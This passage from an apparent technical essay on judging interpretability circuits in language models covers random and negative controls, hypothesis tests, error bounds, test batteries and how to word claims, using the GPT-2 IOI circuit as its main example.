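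The prompts can also introduce the same error every time. Bootstrap samples from the half-arithmetic, half-boxes dataset would nearly all be close to an even mixture, so the search could keep returning the same combined circuit. Replacement values can cause a similar problem. Wang and colleagues avoided using averages over ordinary IOI sentences, which would have inflated their circuit's score by about the same amount in every rerun. Changing the source of the averages would have exposed this mistake, even if rerunning with new seeds and new IOI sentences did not.

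## Checking scores against chance and negative controls

A discovery method can return the same circuit every time even if the circuit's components are no more important than others. If ablating 20 heads lowers a model's accuracy by 30 percentage points, the drop is hard to interpret without knowing the effect of ablating 20 different heads. In *Sparse Transformer*, ablating a circuit of 20 neurons typically cut the probability of the target word to about 12% of its original value, while ablating 11 random neurons left it at 99.8%. The random set was smaller, but ablating nine more random neurons would hardly close that gap.

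### Random circuits of the same size

The first comparison to run is with random sets of the same number of components, using the same prompts and ablation. Suppose the 20-head circuit costs the model 30 points of accuracy, while 100 random sets of 20 heads cost it 6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The z-score is the distance between the circuit and the random average, in standard deviations:

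z = (30 − 6) / 8 = 3

If the standard deviation were 20, z would be only 1.2, and about one random set in nine would do at least as much damage, assuming a bell-shaped distribution. Real distributions are often lopsided, because most random sets do little harm and a few happen to include a vital head. It is safer to count as well:

p = (1 + random sets that do at least as much damage) / (1 + random sets tried)

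With 10 random sets, p can't fall below 0.09, however good the circuit is. With 100 sets it can reach 0.01.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested three language models with about a billion active parameters each. Xu ablated five heads chosen by their attention patterns and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from ablating five random heads in the same layers, repeating the random draw ten times per test. The tasks included IOI and a successor task, in which the model continues a sequence such as the days of the week. Xu reports the ratio of the two drops, and the z-scores below are calculated from the other figures.

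| Heads and model | Drop, in points | Drop from random heads (mean ± SD) | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition (IOI), Pythia 1B | 33 | 4.4 ± 7.3 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Name movers (IOI), OLMoE 1B-7B | 18 | 0.5 ± 5.1 | 34 | 3.4 |
| S-inhibition (IOI), OLMo 1B | 32 | 6.6 ± 9.3 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Successor heads, OLMo 1B | 81 | 57.5 ± 18.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Name movers (IOI), OLMo 1B | 17 | 9.6 ± 8.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
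| Successor heads, Pythia 1B | 38 | 21.0 ± 29.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The largest drop in the table, 81 points from removing successor heads, is not clearly distinguishable from chance. Those heads are in the first layer, where the model processes its input embeddings, so removing almost any heads there does serious harm. Xu warns that random heads are a weak comparison in the earliest layers for this reason. The ratio is also a poor guide. The OLMoE name movers have a ratio of 34, mainly because the random average is close to 0, but their z-score is lower than that of the Pythia heads with a ratio of 7.4.

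One random draw isn't enough for a reliable control. When Xu first tested the S-inhibition heads in OLMo, the single random set raised accuracy by 5 points, and Xu called the ratio "essentially infinite". With ten draws, the ratio fell to 4.8. In the study's set-up, GPT-2 small also preferred the right name on only 57% of IOI prompts, compared with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported, and this discrepancy is unexplained.

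### When random circuits are too easy to beat

A discovered circuit is selected by a search, so it can outscore a randomly drawn set by chance alone. If a researcher scored 100 useless circuits whose results varied only by chance, the best would have a z-score of about 2.5 on average. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which concerns false positives in AI-assisted science generally, therefore recommends running a negative control through the whole procedure, including the selection step. For circuits, that could mean running the search on a task the model never learned. The critic of pruned circuits who invented the "is"/"when" task ran this control, and the search still found an accurate circuit.

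The analysis itself may also be faulty. *Causal Structure is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled* (2026) interprets certain results only if controls that training did not target score within two standard deviations of chance. The paper adopted this rule after a leaky analysis pipeline produced significant results that weren't real.

Random components may also lose simply because they are less important for everything the model does. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recommends control components that match the circuit in layer, kind and general importance as well as number. A practical way to get such a control is to use circuits for other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares both kinds of control. Its random sets had the same size as the circuit and the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks, and ablating them usually did less damage than ablating the circuit. For the second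 comparison, the study defines a specificity gap:

specificity gap = drop on a task from ablating its own circuit − average drop on that task from ablating the other tasks' circuits

| Parts of the circuit | Gap with EAP-IG | Gap with relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

With EAP-IG, a circuit of heads and MLP blocks could beat random sets and still fail the stricter comparison, largely because circuits for different tasks overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. There can also be too few components to build random sets that match a circuit by component type. In the Gemma 2 models, over 90% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. A model has only one MLP block per layer, so few may have been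 left for a random set.

The direction of the effect matters as well as its size. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) tested a group of heads that tended to be active together and got z-scores of −5.64 and −12.94 against random ablation. If the heads formed the proposed circuit, the scores should have been positive, so these large negative scores are evidence against it.

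### Five hypothesis tests

Comparisons with random choices become more precise when the researcher states beforehand what would count as failure. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, by Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, does this with five tests. Each has a null hypothesis, a statement the test assumes until the data contradict it. Most also have a reference distribution, which shows the scores that random choices would produce.

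| Test | Null hypothesis | Reference | The circuit passes if the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on 40–60% of prompts | A fixed probability | Don't contradict the null |
| Independence | With the circuit knocked out, the remaining score on a prompt is unrelated to the full model's score | The same scores, with the prompts shuffled | Don't contradict the null |
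| Minimality | Removing a given connection matters more than removing at least 90% of superfluous ones | Connections from random paths added to the circuit | Don't contradict the null for any connection |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | 100 random circuits of a chosen size | Contradict the null |
| Partial necessity | Knocking out the circuit is worse than knocking out at most 90% of random circuits | 100 random circuits of the same size | Contradict the null |

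Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by taking random walks through the model from input to output, adding each path until the circuit had enough connections. For the minimality test, they added one random path to the circuit being tested, then removed one of the new connections and measured the change. They assumed that the added path did nothing useful, which is reasonable for most paths, but a path could supply something that an incomplete circuit lacks.

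The sufficiency test is stricter than "better than 90%" suggests. With 100 random circuits, the candidate has to beat at least 96, because a circuit that truly beats 90% of random circuits would do that well less than 5% of the time.

Shi and colleagues tested two Tracr-compiled circuits with known algorithms and four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. The induction circuit completes repeated sequences, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in Python documentation. Both come from small attention-only transformers.

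| Test | Tracr (both) | Induction | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Sufficiency: size of random circuits beaten, as a share of the model | – | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Partial necessity, against circuits from the complement | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
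| Partial necessity, against circuits from the whole model | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The docstring result is unclear. The paper's main table marks the circuit as minimal, but according to an appendix, only the induction and Tracr circuits pass, and fewer than half of the docstring circuit's connections stand out from the random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than failures are clearer, because Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and about 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

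Failing the equivalence test doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit matches the model poorly, because the test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. The IOI circuit failed after outscoring the model on 24% of prompts, and the induction circuit failed after doing so on 3%. A circuit that scored 0.01 lower than the model on every prompt would also fail, while one that scored far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass.

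Outperforming random circuits that keep 90% of the model's connections is fairly weak evidence for a circuit, because those random circuits lack, on average, about a tenth of the connections the task needs. If a task needed 30 particular connections, and each had an independent 90% chance of being included, only about 4% of random circuits would have them all.

A circuit can also pass any of the first three tests just because there are too few data to reject the test's favourable assumption about it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for the equivalence and independence tests, which almost any imperfect circuit would fail with enough data. The induction data set, for example, had only 40 sequences. The sufficiency and partial necessity tests start from an unfavourable assumption, so a pass is positive evidence for the circuit, though only relative to the random circuits the researcher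 chose.

In the partial necessity test on IOI and Greater-Than, knocking out the whole model surprisingly did less damage than knocking out only the circuit. This happened when the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone can't establish a circuit's quality. The IOI result may occur because knocking out only the circuit leaves components that push the output towards the wrong name, while replacing everything leaves the model roughly neutral.

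### Mechanistic unit tests

Random circuits can't show whether an explanation is too broad. Suppose a researcher claims that some heads detect a repeated name, but the heads actually respond to any name. Ablating them would still damage IOI more than ablating random heads would. *When Circuits Are Too Broad*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes four checks for this kind of mistake, called mechanistic unit tests. For the IOI circuit, they might look like this:

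| Check | Example | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism survives irrelevant rewording | Replace "went to the store" with "walked to the park" | It depends on the template |
| It stays inactive on matched negatives | End with "Susan gave a drink to", so that no name repeats | It responds to names in general |
| Intervening on it doesn't damage other tasks | Ablate the circuit and test subject-verb agreement | Its components matter for many tasks |
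| It beats cheap baselines with the same budget | Compare it with 26 heads chosen by a fast attribution score | The detailed analysis adds little |

A matched negative should resemble the original prompt in everything except the property the mechanism supposedly detects. For a feature said to represent danger, a good negative for "the bridge is dangerous" would be "the bridge is not dangerous". A feature that merely detects the word "dangerous" would respond just as strongly to both.

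The damage to other tasks depends on how strong the intervention is. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* therefore plots the effect on the target behaviour against the damage to other tasks at several strengths, and calls the result a specificity frontier. Suppose one intervention removes 60% of the target behaviour and lowers accuracy on other tasks by 2 points, while another also removes 60% but lowers accuracy on other tasks by 20 points. The two would look equally good in a study that reported only the effect on the target behaviour.

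The checks exposed failures in a controlled case study and in a small pilot with distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2. In both, the supposed mechanism sometimes depended on particular words or mishandled negation, which evidence about the target behaviour alone did not reveal. A pilot on one small model can show that the checks find real problems, but not how common those problems are in published circuits. The tiny specificity gaps in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* suggest that many circuits made of whole components would fail the check on other tasks.

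### Three checks on learned circuits

In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a reinforcement-learning agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small by removing connections. The agent's reward increased as circuits got smaller and fell sharply if their faithfulness dropped below a set target. Such an agent may learn to produce circuits that score well without matching the real mechanism, so Khadka added three checks that weren't part of the reward.

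The checks covered seven behaviours that the agent had not trained on. Necessity and specificity both use f, a KL-based faithfulness score that is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the full model.

| Check | How Khadka measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of known components | Share of the components named in earlier studies that the circuit contains | 42 of 44, over six behaviours |
| Necessity | f after ablating the circuit | Between −0.05 and 0.04 |
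| Specificity | f for a random circuit of the same size | 0.00 for all seven |

The recovery figure also needs a chance level, even though it looks like the strongest evidence because people found those components without using the agent's reward. The graph has about 32,000 connections between 158 nodes, so a typical node has about 400. The agent's circuits for these behaviours had between 480 and 1,175 connections. Even a random circuit of 480 connections would include about six to or from a typical node. If one connection is enough for a component to count as recovered, a random circuit would also recover nearly all of the known components. A fairer test would compare the number of connections each known component keeps with the number expected by chance.

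"Specificity" here has a narrower meaning than in the mechanistic unit tests. Khadka's check shows that the choice of connections matters, but not that the circuit is specific to its task. Random circuits are also very easy to beat here, because a few hundred connections drawn from 32,000 are unlikely to form a working route from input to output.

Khadka also ran harder comparisons, with mixed results. The agent started from the 3,000 connections that EAP-IG ranked highest, so a simpler baseline is to keep the top of that ranking without using the agent. At equal size, the agent's circuits were at least as faithful as this baseline's on nine of ten behaviours. But ACDC found smaller circuits than the agent on nine of the ten when both aimed for an f of at least 0.9. For IOI, ACDC's circuit had 211 connections and the agent's had 1,123. The agent's circuits therefore contain many connections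 that the behaviours probably don't need, which neither the necessity check nor the random comparison could have revealed.

At the same circuit size, the EAP-IG ranking would have dropped between 30% and 50% of the connections the agent kept. Deleting these connections lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours, which Khadka takes as a sign that the agent kept important connections the ranking would have missed. That conclusion would be stronger with another chance comparison, because deleting up to half of a circuit would usually do some damage regardless of which connections were removed.

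### Stopping when the result looks good

Even a good comparison can mislead if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look favourable. Suppose a circuit's true average recovery is exactly 0.90, and a researcher wants to show that it differs from 0.90. A single test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of finding a difference by mistake. If the researcher instead tests after every 100 prompts and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 14% with five checks and keeps rising with more.

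Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers error bounds that stay valid however often the researcher looks. The simpler version divides the 5% error allowance among all possible looks. After n prompts, it allows an error probability of:

δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

These allowances add up to 5% even if the test runs forever. For scores between 0 and 1, the margin on either side of the average is then:

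bₙ = √(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n))

With 2,000 prompts the margin is 0.070. If the researcher had fixed the number of prompts in advance and looked only once, the same kind of bound would have given 0.030, so allowing looks at any time more than doubles the margin.

The second version is usually much tighter, because it takes advantage of scores that vary little. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the true average is m. After each prompt with score B, the gambler's capital is multiplied by:

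1 + λ(B − m)

Here λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing the score. If the average is m, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches £20 is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out any value of m for which the capital reaches £20. Scores consistently above or below m make the capital grow quickly.

Asiaee tested indirect object identification (IOI) circuits in GPT-2 small by denoising, which means running the model on corrupted prompts while restoring the clean activations of each circuit's heads. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the behaviour on average. The betting method established that the true average was at least 90% after 102 samples and at least 95% after 357. The simpler method needed 1,875 samples to establish 90% and couldn't establish 95% within the limit of 2,000.

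The guarantee requires scores with known limits, which Asiaee gets by setting recovery values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A circuit that recovers 130% therefore gets the same score as one that recovers 100%. The prompts must also be independent draws from a stated population. Researchers may concentrate on interventions that look likely to fail, but they must choose each one before seeing its score and then reweight the results to match the original plan.

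The bound applies only to the interventions in that plan. In a separate experiment on a network that classifies handwritten digits, Asiaee kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer and swapped activations between pairs of images. The reduced network matched the original 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

Asiaee also ran 500 simulations per setting to check how often the bounds contained the true value. The simple bounds contained it in every run, and the betting bounds contained it in 93% to 100% of runs. Asiaee describes the betting bounds' results as at or above the promised level in every case, but the 93% result meets that description only if the promised level was 93% or less.

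A precise score can still be weak evidence for a circuit. Three name-mover heads alone recovered 96.4% of the behaviour, and the betting method needed only 110 samples to establish a score of at least 0.90. The heads score this high because restoring them copies in an answer that the rest of the model has already computed. Tight error bounds can't fix a test that incomplete circuits pass so easily. They also don't account for selection among circuits unless the researcher adjusts them. Someone who scores 20 circuits and reports the best would have to divide the 5% error allowance by 20, leaving 0.25% for each.

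## Combining the tests into a verdict

Restoring three name-mover heads recovers 96% of the IOI behaviour in one test, but those heads are not the whole mechanism. A researcher judging a circuit therefore has to consider several results together and decide which claim is consistent with all of them. It helps to choose the claim before running the tests, because a claim written afterwards will tend to fit the results.

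### A working order

1. Write down the claim and the pass marks. The claim should name the model, the components, the prompts, the measure, the ablation and any parts left running. It should also specify whether the circuit is enough for the behaviour, necessary for it, or the only part of the model that can produce it.
2. Divide the prompts into separate batches for finding the circuit, testing it and making a final check.
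3. Check the measure, then run the controls: random sets of the same size, circuits for other tasks, and a search on a task the model never learned.
4. Measure faithfulness on new prompts, under at least two ablations.
5. Test completeness, first by ablating the whole circuit and then with smaller knockouts.
6. Sweep the threshold, the size limit and the order of removal.
7. Repeat the whole search with new samples, seeds and wordings.
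8. State the strongest claim that survives.

The controls come early because they show what counts as a high or low score on the other tests. Faithfulness comes before completeness because it takes only a few runs, and because a circuit that can't match the intact model fails the completeness test before any components are knocked out. The sweep and the repeats come last because each requires many new searches. A modest claim needs fewer tests, so someone claiming only that ten heads contribute to a behaviour can stop after the controls.

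Researchers often repair a circuit after it fails a test. If a knockout reveals a backup head, they will probably add it. The result is a new circuit and has to be scored on prompts that played no part in the repair, which is the purpose of the final batch.

Checking how a study measures success takes minutes, and doing it before reproducing any results can save weeks. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks from patients' descriptions. The auditors inspect the data, test the corrupted prompts and reproduce the main results. They don't notice until the eighth step that the study measured success only by the probability of the "urgent" label. When they use the logit difference instead, several supposedly important components have little effect or a negative one, and the central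 claim fails.

### Where pass marks come from

Most pass marks in this field are conventions. The Mechanistic Validity site sets 70% recovery as the minimum for sufficiency, but no theory justifies that exact cutoff. For stability, one tentative proposal is to call a circuit stable at an overlap of 0.8.

A pass mark is easier to defend if it comes from a control, and the control has to resemble the model under test. In the small two-rule transformers from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, an overlap of 0.5 would separate one mechanism from two. The same pass mark would fail in Pythia-1.4B, where even circuits for a single copying task overlapped by less than 0.5.

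The intended use can also determine the passing threshold. If a developer plans to switch off a behaviour by ablating the circuit, and even 1% of the behaviour would do harm, the complement has to score below 1%, even if other researchers accept higher scores.

### From results to wording

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers often claim more than their evidence supports. They say a circuit study typically shows that ablating the circuit changes the model's behaviour on the tested prompts. This result doesn't show that the behaviour has a unique location in the model, although researchers often write as if it did.

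The table below lists common patterns of results and the strongest wording each one justifies. A circuit passes the controls if ablating it does clearly more damage than ablating comparable sets.

| Controls | Faithfulness | Completeness | Pruning sweep | Repeats | Strongest wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Any | Any | Any | Any | "We found no evidence that these components matter more than others." |
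| Beats random sets but not other tasks' circuits | Any | Any | Any | Any | "These components matter to the model, but perhaps not for this task in particular." |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | Any | Any | "These components contribute to the behaviour." |
| Pass | Fail | Passes the complement test only | Any | Any | "Ablating these components removes the behaviour, but they can't produce it alone." |
| Pass | Pass | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | "This set is enough to produce the behaviour under this ablation." |
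| Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | "This set is enough, and our search finds it consistently, but other parts of the model also affect the behaviour." |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | "A circuit of about this size does the job, but some of its members depend on our settings." |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | "This is one circuit that does the job, and another sample could give a different one." |
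| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | "This circuit produces the behaviour on these prompts, we found no other route, and our search keeps returning it." |

An untested criterion never counts as a pass. If a result holds under only one ablation, the wording has to name that ablation. The table covers only which components belong to the circuit. A claim about what they do, such as "this head copies names", needs separate evidence, like the experiment that separated names from positions in the S-inhibition heads.

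### What existing batteries leave out

Several groups have already assembled batteries, or sets of tests meant to catch different failures. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a software library that offers thirteen ways of finding a circuit and six diagnostics for testing it:

| Diagnostic | What the library does |
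|---|---|
| Causal patching | Gives everything outside the circuit its activations from a corrupted prompt |
| Ablation faithfulness | Replaces everything outside the circuit with zeros or averages |
| Stability | Repeats the search on new samples and compares the members and their rankings |
| Robustness | Rescores the circuit on paraphrases, added distractions and other corruptions |
| Baseline comparison | Compares the circuit with random sets and with the components that have the largest weights |
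| Generalisation | Scores the circuit on a related task |

Causal patching and ablation faithfulness both measure faithfulness, but both are worth reporting because they can disagree badly. For IOI in Gemma-2-2B, the same circuit scored 1.00 with patching and 0.24 with zero ablation. The stability diagnostic tests reliability. None of the six diagnostics ablates the circuit itself or varies its size, so they don't test completeness or pruning sensitivity.

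The missing size sweep matters for reading the published scores. Most experiments removed the lowest-ranked 30% of components. In Llama-3.2-1B, that left 371 of 528 components, so the circuit was 70% of the model, and it would be surprising if it couldn't do the task. The stability scores, which ranged from 0.80 to 0.92 over three samples, look less impressive at that size because two random sets that each kept 70% of the components would overlap by about 0.54.

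Seth and colleagues use one result to argue for reporting several measures together. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a method called CD-T found a circuit with faithfulness scores of 0.89 with patching and 1.00 with ablation, but its 15 highest-ranked components included none of the 15 published IOI heads used for comparison. The lack of overlap is limited evidence of a rival mechanism, because the two lists mostly describe different parts of the network. CD-T's top 15 included all 12 of the model's MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running when they tested their heads. The faithfulness scores are also for the whole circuit, while the overlap covers only its top 15 components.

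Lan and colleagues instead use a ten-item checklist for papers that claim to have found a minimal circuit. A language model reads the write-up and marks whether it contains clear evidence for each item, such as sufficiency, necessity, null baselines and performance on held-out data. Their example, a toy explanation of IOI, passed eight items. It failed the other two because it included no tests of several random seeds or of ties in the pruning order.

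Those two items cover reliability and part of pruning sensitivity, which CircuitKIT's diagnostics don't address. Completeness is again missing from the checklist, although a longer guide for auditors in the same paper includes a check for redundant components. The larger limitation is that the language model doesn't rerun any experiments, so a paper could pass by reporting all ten kinds of evidence even if the evidence were wrong. Lan and colleagues warn against treating any checklist as proof of quality, and their main proposal is a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms.

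Mechanistic Validity, the website that sorts evidence into families, also gives verdicts in words. According to its *Design Principles*, most studies of one model and one task should get "Causally suggestive" or "Mechanistically supported". "Triangulated" requires evidence from other tasks or model sizes, and "Validated" requires a full audit of all five of the site's types of validity.

| Criterion | CircuitKIT | Audit checklist | Mechanistic Validity |
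|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Two diagnostics | Sufficiency item | Sufficiency criterion |
| Completeness | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Pruning sensitivity | Missing | Ties in greedy pruning only | No separate criterion |
| Reliability | Stability across samples | Multiple seeds | Criterion for scores, not membership |
| How it works | Software runs the tests | A language model reads the write-up | A person weighs published evidence |

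All three batteries test necessity or sufficiency in some way, but none requires the knockout test that exposed the missing parts of the IOI circuit. A researcher using any of them should add that test and a size sweep.

### One number or a profile

CircuitKIT has an optional seventh diagnostic, a reliability index for people who use a circuit to modify a model. It combines three sub-scores between 0 and 1:

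RI = 3 / (1/R₁ + 1/R₂ + 1/R₃)

R₁ measures how well the component rankings agree across repeated searches, R₂ is the average size of the modification's effect, and R₃ is how steady that effect is. The formula takes the harmonic mean of the three, which a single low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a harmonic mean of 0.54.

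The penalty is sensible, but the index doesn't show which problem lowered it. It is 0.54 whether the rankings disagree, the effect is small or the effect is erratic, and each problem has a different remedy. The scaling can also be misleading. R₁ is (ρ + 1)/2, where ρ is the average rank correlation, so unrelated rankings get 0.5 instead of 0. The index would then be 0.75 if the effect were perfectly strong and steady. Seth and colleagues report no values for the index because they ran most of their studies with only one seed. They keep the other six diagnostics separate.

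Mechanistic Validity rejects summary scores because two circuits can have the same total but very different weaknesses. A total would also let a researcher make up for a missing kind of evidence by collecting more of another.

Requiring a pass on every test avoids this problem but can reject many sound circuits. If each of five tests wrongly fails a sound circuit 10% of the time, independently of the others, a sound circuit will fail at least one test 41% of the time. With a profile of results across the tests, readers can see whether a failure was narrow and whether it matters for the claim.

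A researcher who reports a profile of separate scores can still emphasise the favourable ones. Fixing the claim and pass marks before testing limits this. A combined index is still useful for sorting hundreds of automatically generated circuits, provided that someone checks the separate scores before making a claim about any one circuit.

### A verdict on the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit has been through more tests than almost any other, though different researchers ran them at different times and nobody fixed the pass marks in advance. Its profile looks like this:

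| Test | Main results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Ablating it does more damage than ablating most random circuits of the same size | Pass against random circuits |
| Faithfulness | 87% when averages replace the other heads, but over 100% or below 0% in some other set-ups | Pass under one ablation |
| Completeness | The worst knockout found opens a gap of 3.09, when the model's full score is 3.56 | Fail |
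| Pruning sensitivity | A single 2% cut-off for backup heads, with no published sweep | Not properly tested |
| Reliability | A manual search, done once | Not tested |

The median overlap between automatically discovered IOI circuits is 4%, which suggests that the 26-head circuit found by hand might not do well on the last two tests. But the overlap was measured for automated methods, so it doesn't show whether a second team working by hand would have chosen the same heads.

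Another reason for caution about the faithfulness result is an online comment, cited by Lan and colleagues, from a researcher who retested the circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only fractions of the original logit difference. The researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers, so they don't refute the result.

I think these results support, at most, roughly the wording in the fifth row of the wording table, with a warning added: "In GPT-2 small, with the MLP layers running, these 26 heads are enough to keep most of the preference for the right name on template sentences when averages replace the other heads. Something outside the circuit also affects the behaviour."

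Mechanistic Validity gives the verdict "Causally suggestive, approaching Mechanistically supported". The site rates the interpretation as strong, the measurements as partial, and the evidence from other models and kinds of intervention as weak. It lists four main gaps: whether ablating the circuit damages other tasks, whether the full analysis holds under other ablations, how uncertain the 87% figure is, and whether other circuits could perform the task as well.

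These are real gaps, and the point about rival circuits is stronger now that *All Circuits Lead to Rome* has found two IOI circuits with few connections in common. But the site's list leaves out the failed completeness test, which Wang and colleagues reported themselves, and mentions the backup heads mainly as a complication for minimality. Given the failed test, "Causally suggestive" seems about right and "approaching Mechanistically supported" seems generous.

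Some of the reasoning behind the verdict is also weak. To check whether the circuit is specific to IOI, the site sets out a grid of three circuits and four tasks, but it fills in only one of the twelve cells. The entry there is an 87% drop in IOI performance when the circuit is ablated, which is wrong because 87% is the circuit's faithfulness score.

The site also contradicts itself about the algorithm. It concludes in one passage that the evidence supports the published account of how the heads find the right name, and in another that there is no valid evidence for any claim about the algorithm. Both conclusions go too far. The S-inhibition experiment directly tested what one group of heads passes on, but nobody has tested every step to the same standard. The site also counts the account's coherence as a strength, but coherence is a form of plausibility.

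### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Even if a circuit passes every test, other circuits might pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how often this happens in networks small enough that they could list every circuit.

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, then searched for explanations in two ways.

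The first search started from circuits. It ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, it listed the logic gates each neuron could represent, often more than one. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one input is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. It is an OR gate if we count outputs above 0.3 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only outputs above 0.7. Later neurons have to fit whichever reading we choose, but each circuit still had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 across all 85.

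The other search started from algorithms. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler gates, and they tested two:

(A OR B) AND (A NAND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

To test whether certain neurons hold the NAND value, we can copy their activations from one run of the network to another. NAND is 1 unless both inputs are 1. When A is 1 and B is 0, the OR and NAND values are both 1, so the algorithm outputs 1. When A and B are both 1, the NAND value is 0. Putting that 0 into the first case changes the algorithm's output to 0. If the neurons hold the NAND value, copying their activations from the second case into the first should also change the network's output to 0.

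Both algorithms passed tests of this kind perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different ways. So the same network appeared to run two different algorithms, each in several places.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations the circuit search found rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

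These counts overstate the problem for a circuit that has passed the full set of tests. The 85 circuits had to pass only a faithfulness test, and some are probably copies of others with harmless extra connections. Tests of completeness and minimality might rule out some of the 85, as they did with the faithful circuits in the invented network. They wouldn't do much to narrow down the hundreds of interpretations of each circuit, because none of the four criteria concerns what the components compute.

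Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently from tiny networks trained on logic gates, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. That seems fair, given the rival IOI circuits in GPT-2 small.

Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available tests can't tell apart. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Passing every test rules out the explanations that the tests could distinguish from the favoured one, and a new kind of intervention might rule out more. No finite set of experiments tries every intervention on every input, so the result always depends on what the researchers tried.

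### Assumptions that papers leave out

If ablating a group of heads destroys a behaviour, concluding that those heads normally produce it requires further assumptions, which Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call identification assumptions. They list three for activation patching: the circuit includes every causal route, patching doesn't switch on a normally dormant route, and the measure captures the behaviour of interest.

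An audit in May 2026 covered ten well-known interpretability papers, including the IOI study. None had a section setting out its identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None included a test that could have proved an assumption wrong, although three had a partial check. Five papers treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumed, and another three partly did this. The other two kept the measure and the assumptions separate, and both were critiques of existing methods.

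The audit shows that the omission occurs in several branches of the field, but not how common it is. Its papers were chosen deliberately, and one person coded them. The paper presenting the audit also reports that two coders found no assumptions section in any of 30 papers. That adds very little, because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they could not have seen an assumptions section in the main text.

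Lin and Liu are also somewhat unfair to the IOI study. Its completeness test already checked the assumption they want tested, that the circuit includes every route, and Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit failed. Lin and Liu also fault the study for not addressing a concern about dormant routes that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024, two years after the IOI paper first appeared.

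Their proposed remedy is still sensible and takes little work. Authors would state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy behind it, list the assumptions, test at least one and explain what would change if an assumption failed. A researcher following the working order could do most of this in the first step. For IOI, they might write: "We assume that replacing heads with averages doesn't activate routes that are normally unused. If it does, the 87% may include work that the intact model does elsewhere."

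### When prediction or control is enough

A pragmatist might reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, or even true, as long as it helps people predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues consider this view reasonable. They describe a dispute in which critics argued that distributed alignment search could misrepresent a model's mechanism, and defenders answered partly that people could still use the explanations to predict and control the model's behaviour. For example, if an edit stops a model from insulting people, the model's users may not care which of 500 explanations of the edited circuit is correct.

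Experiments by Seth and colleagues suggest that interpretability results should be tested directly on their intended use where possible, because faithfulness was an unreliable guide to usefulness. In one experiment, they removed 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using different methods to decide which components were least important, and tested the smaller models on yes/no questions. A circuit method called IBCircuit kept 98.6% of the original accuracy. EAP-IG kept 57.1%, not much more than the 51.9% kept by removing components at random. Across ten ways of ranking components, higher patching faithfulness went with lower accuracy after pruning (ρ = −0.78). This result covers one model and one task, and the relationship changes sign on other tasks.

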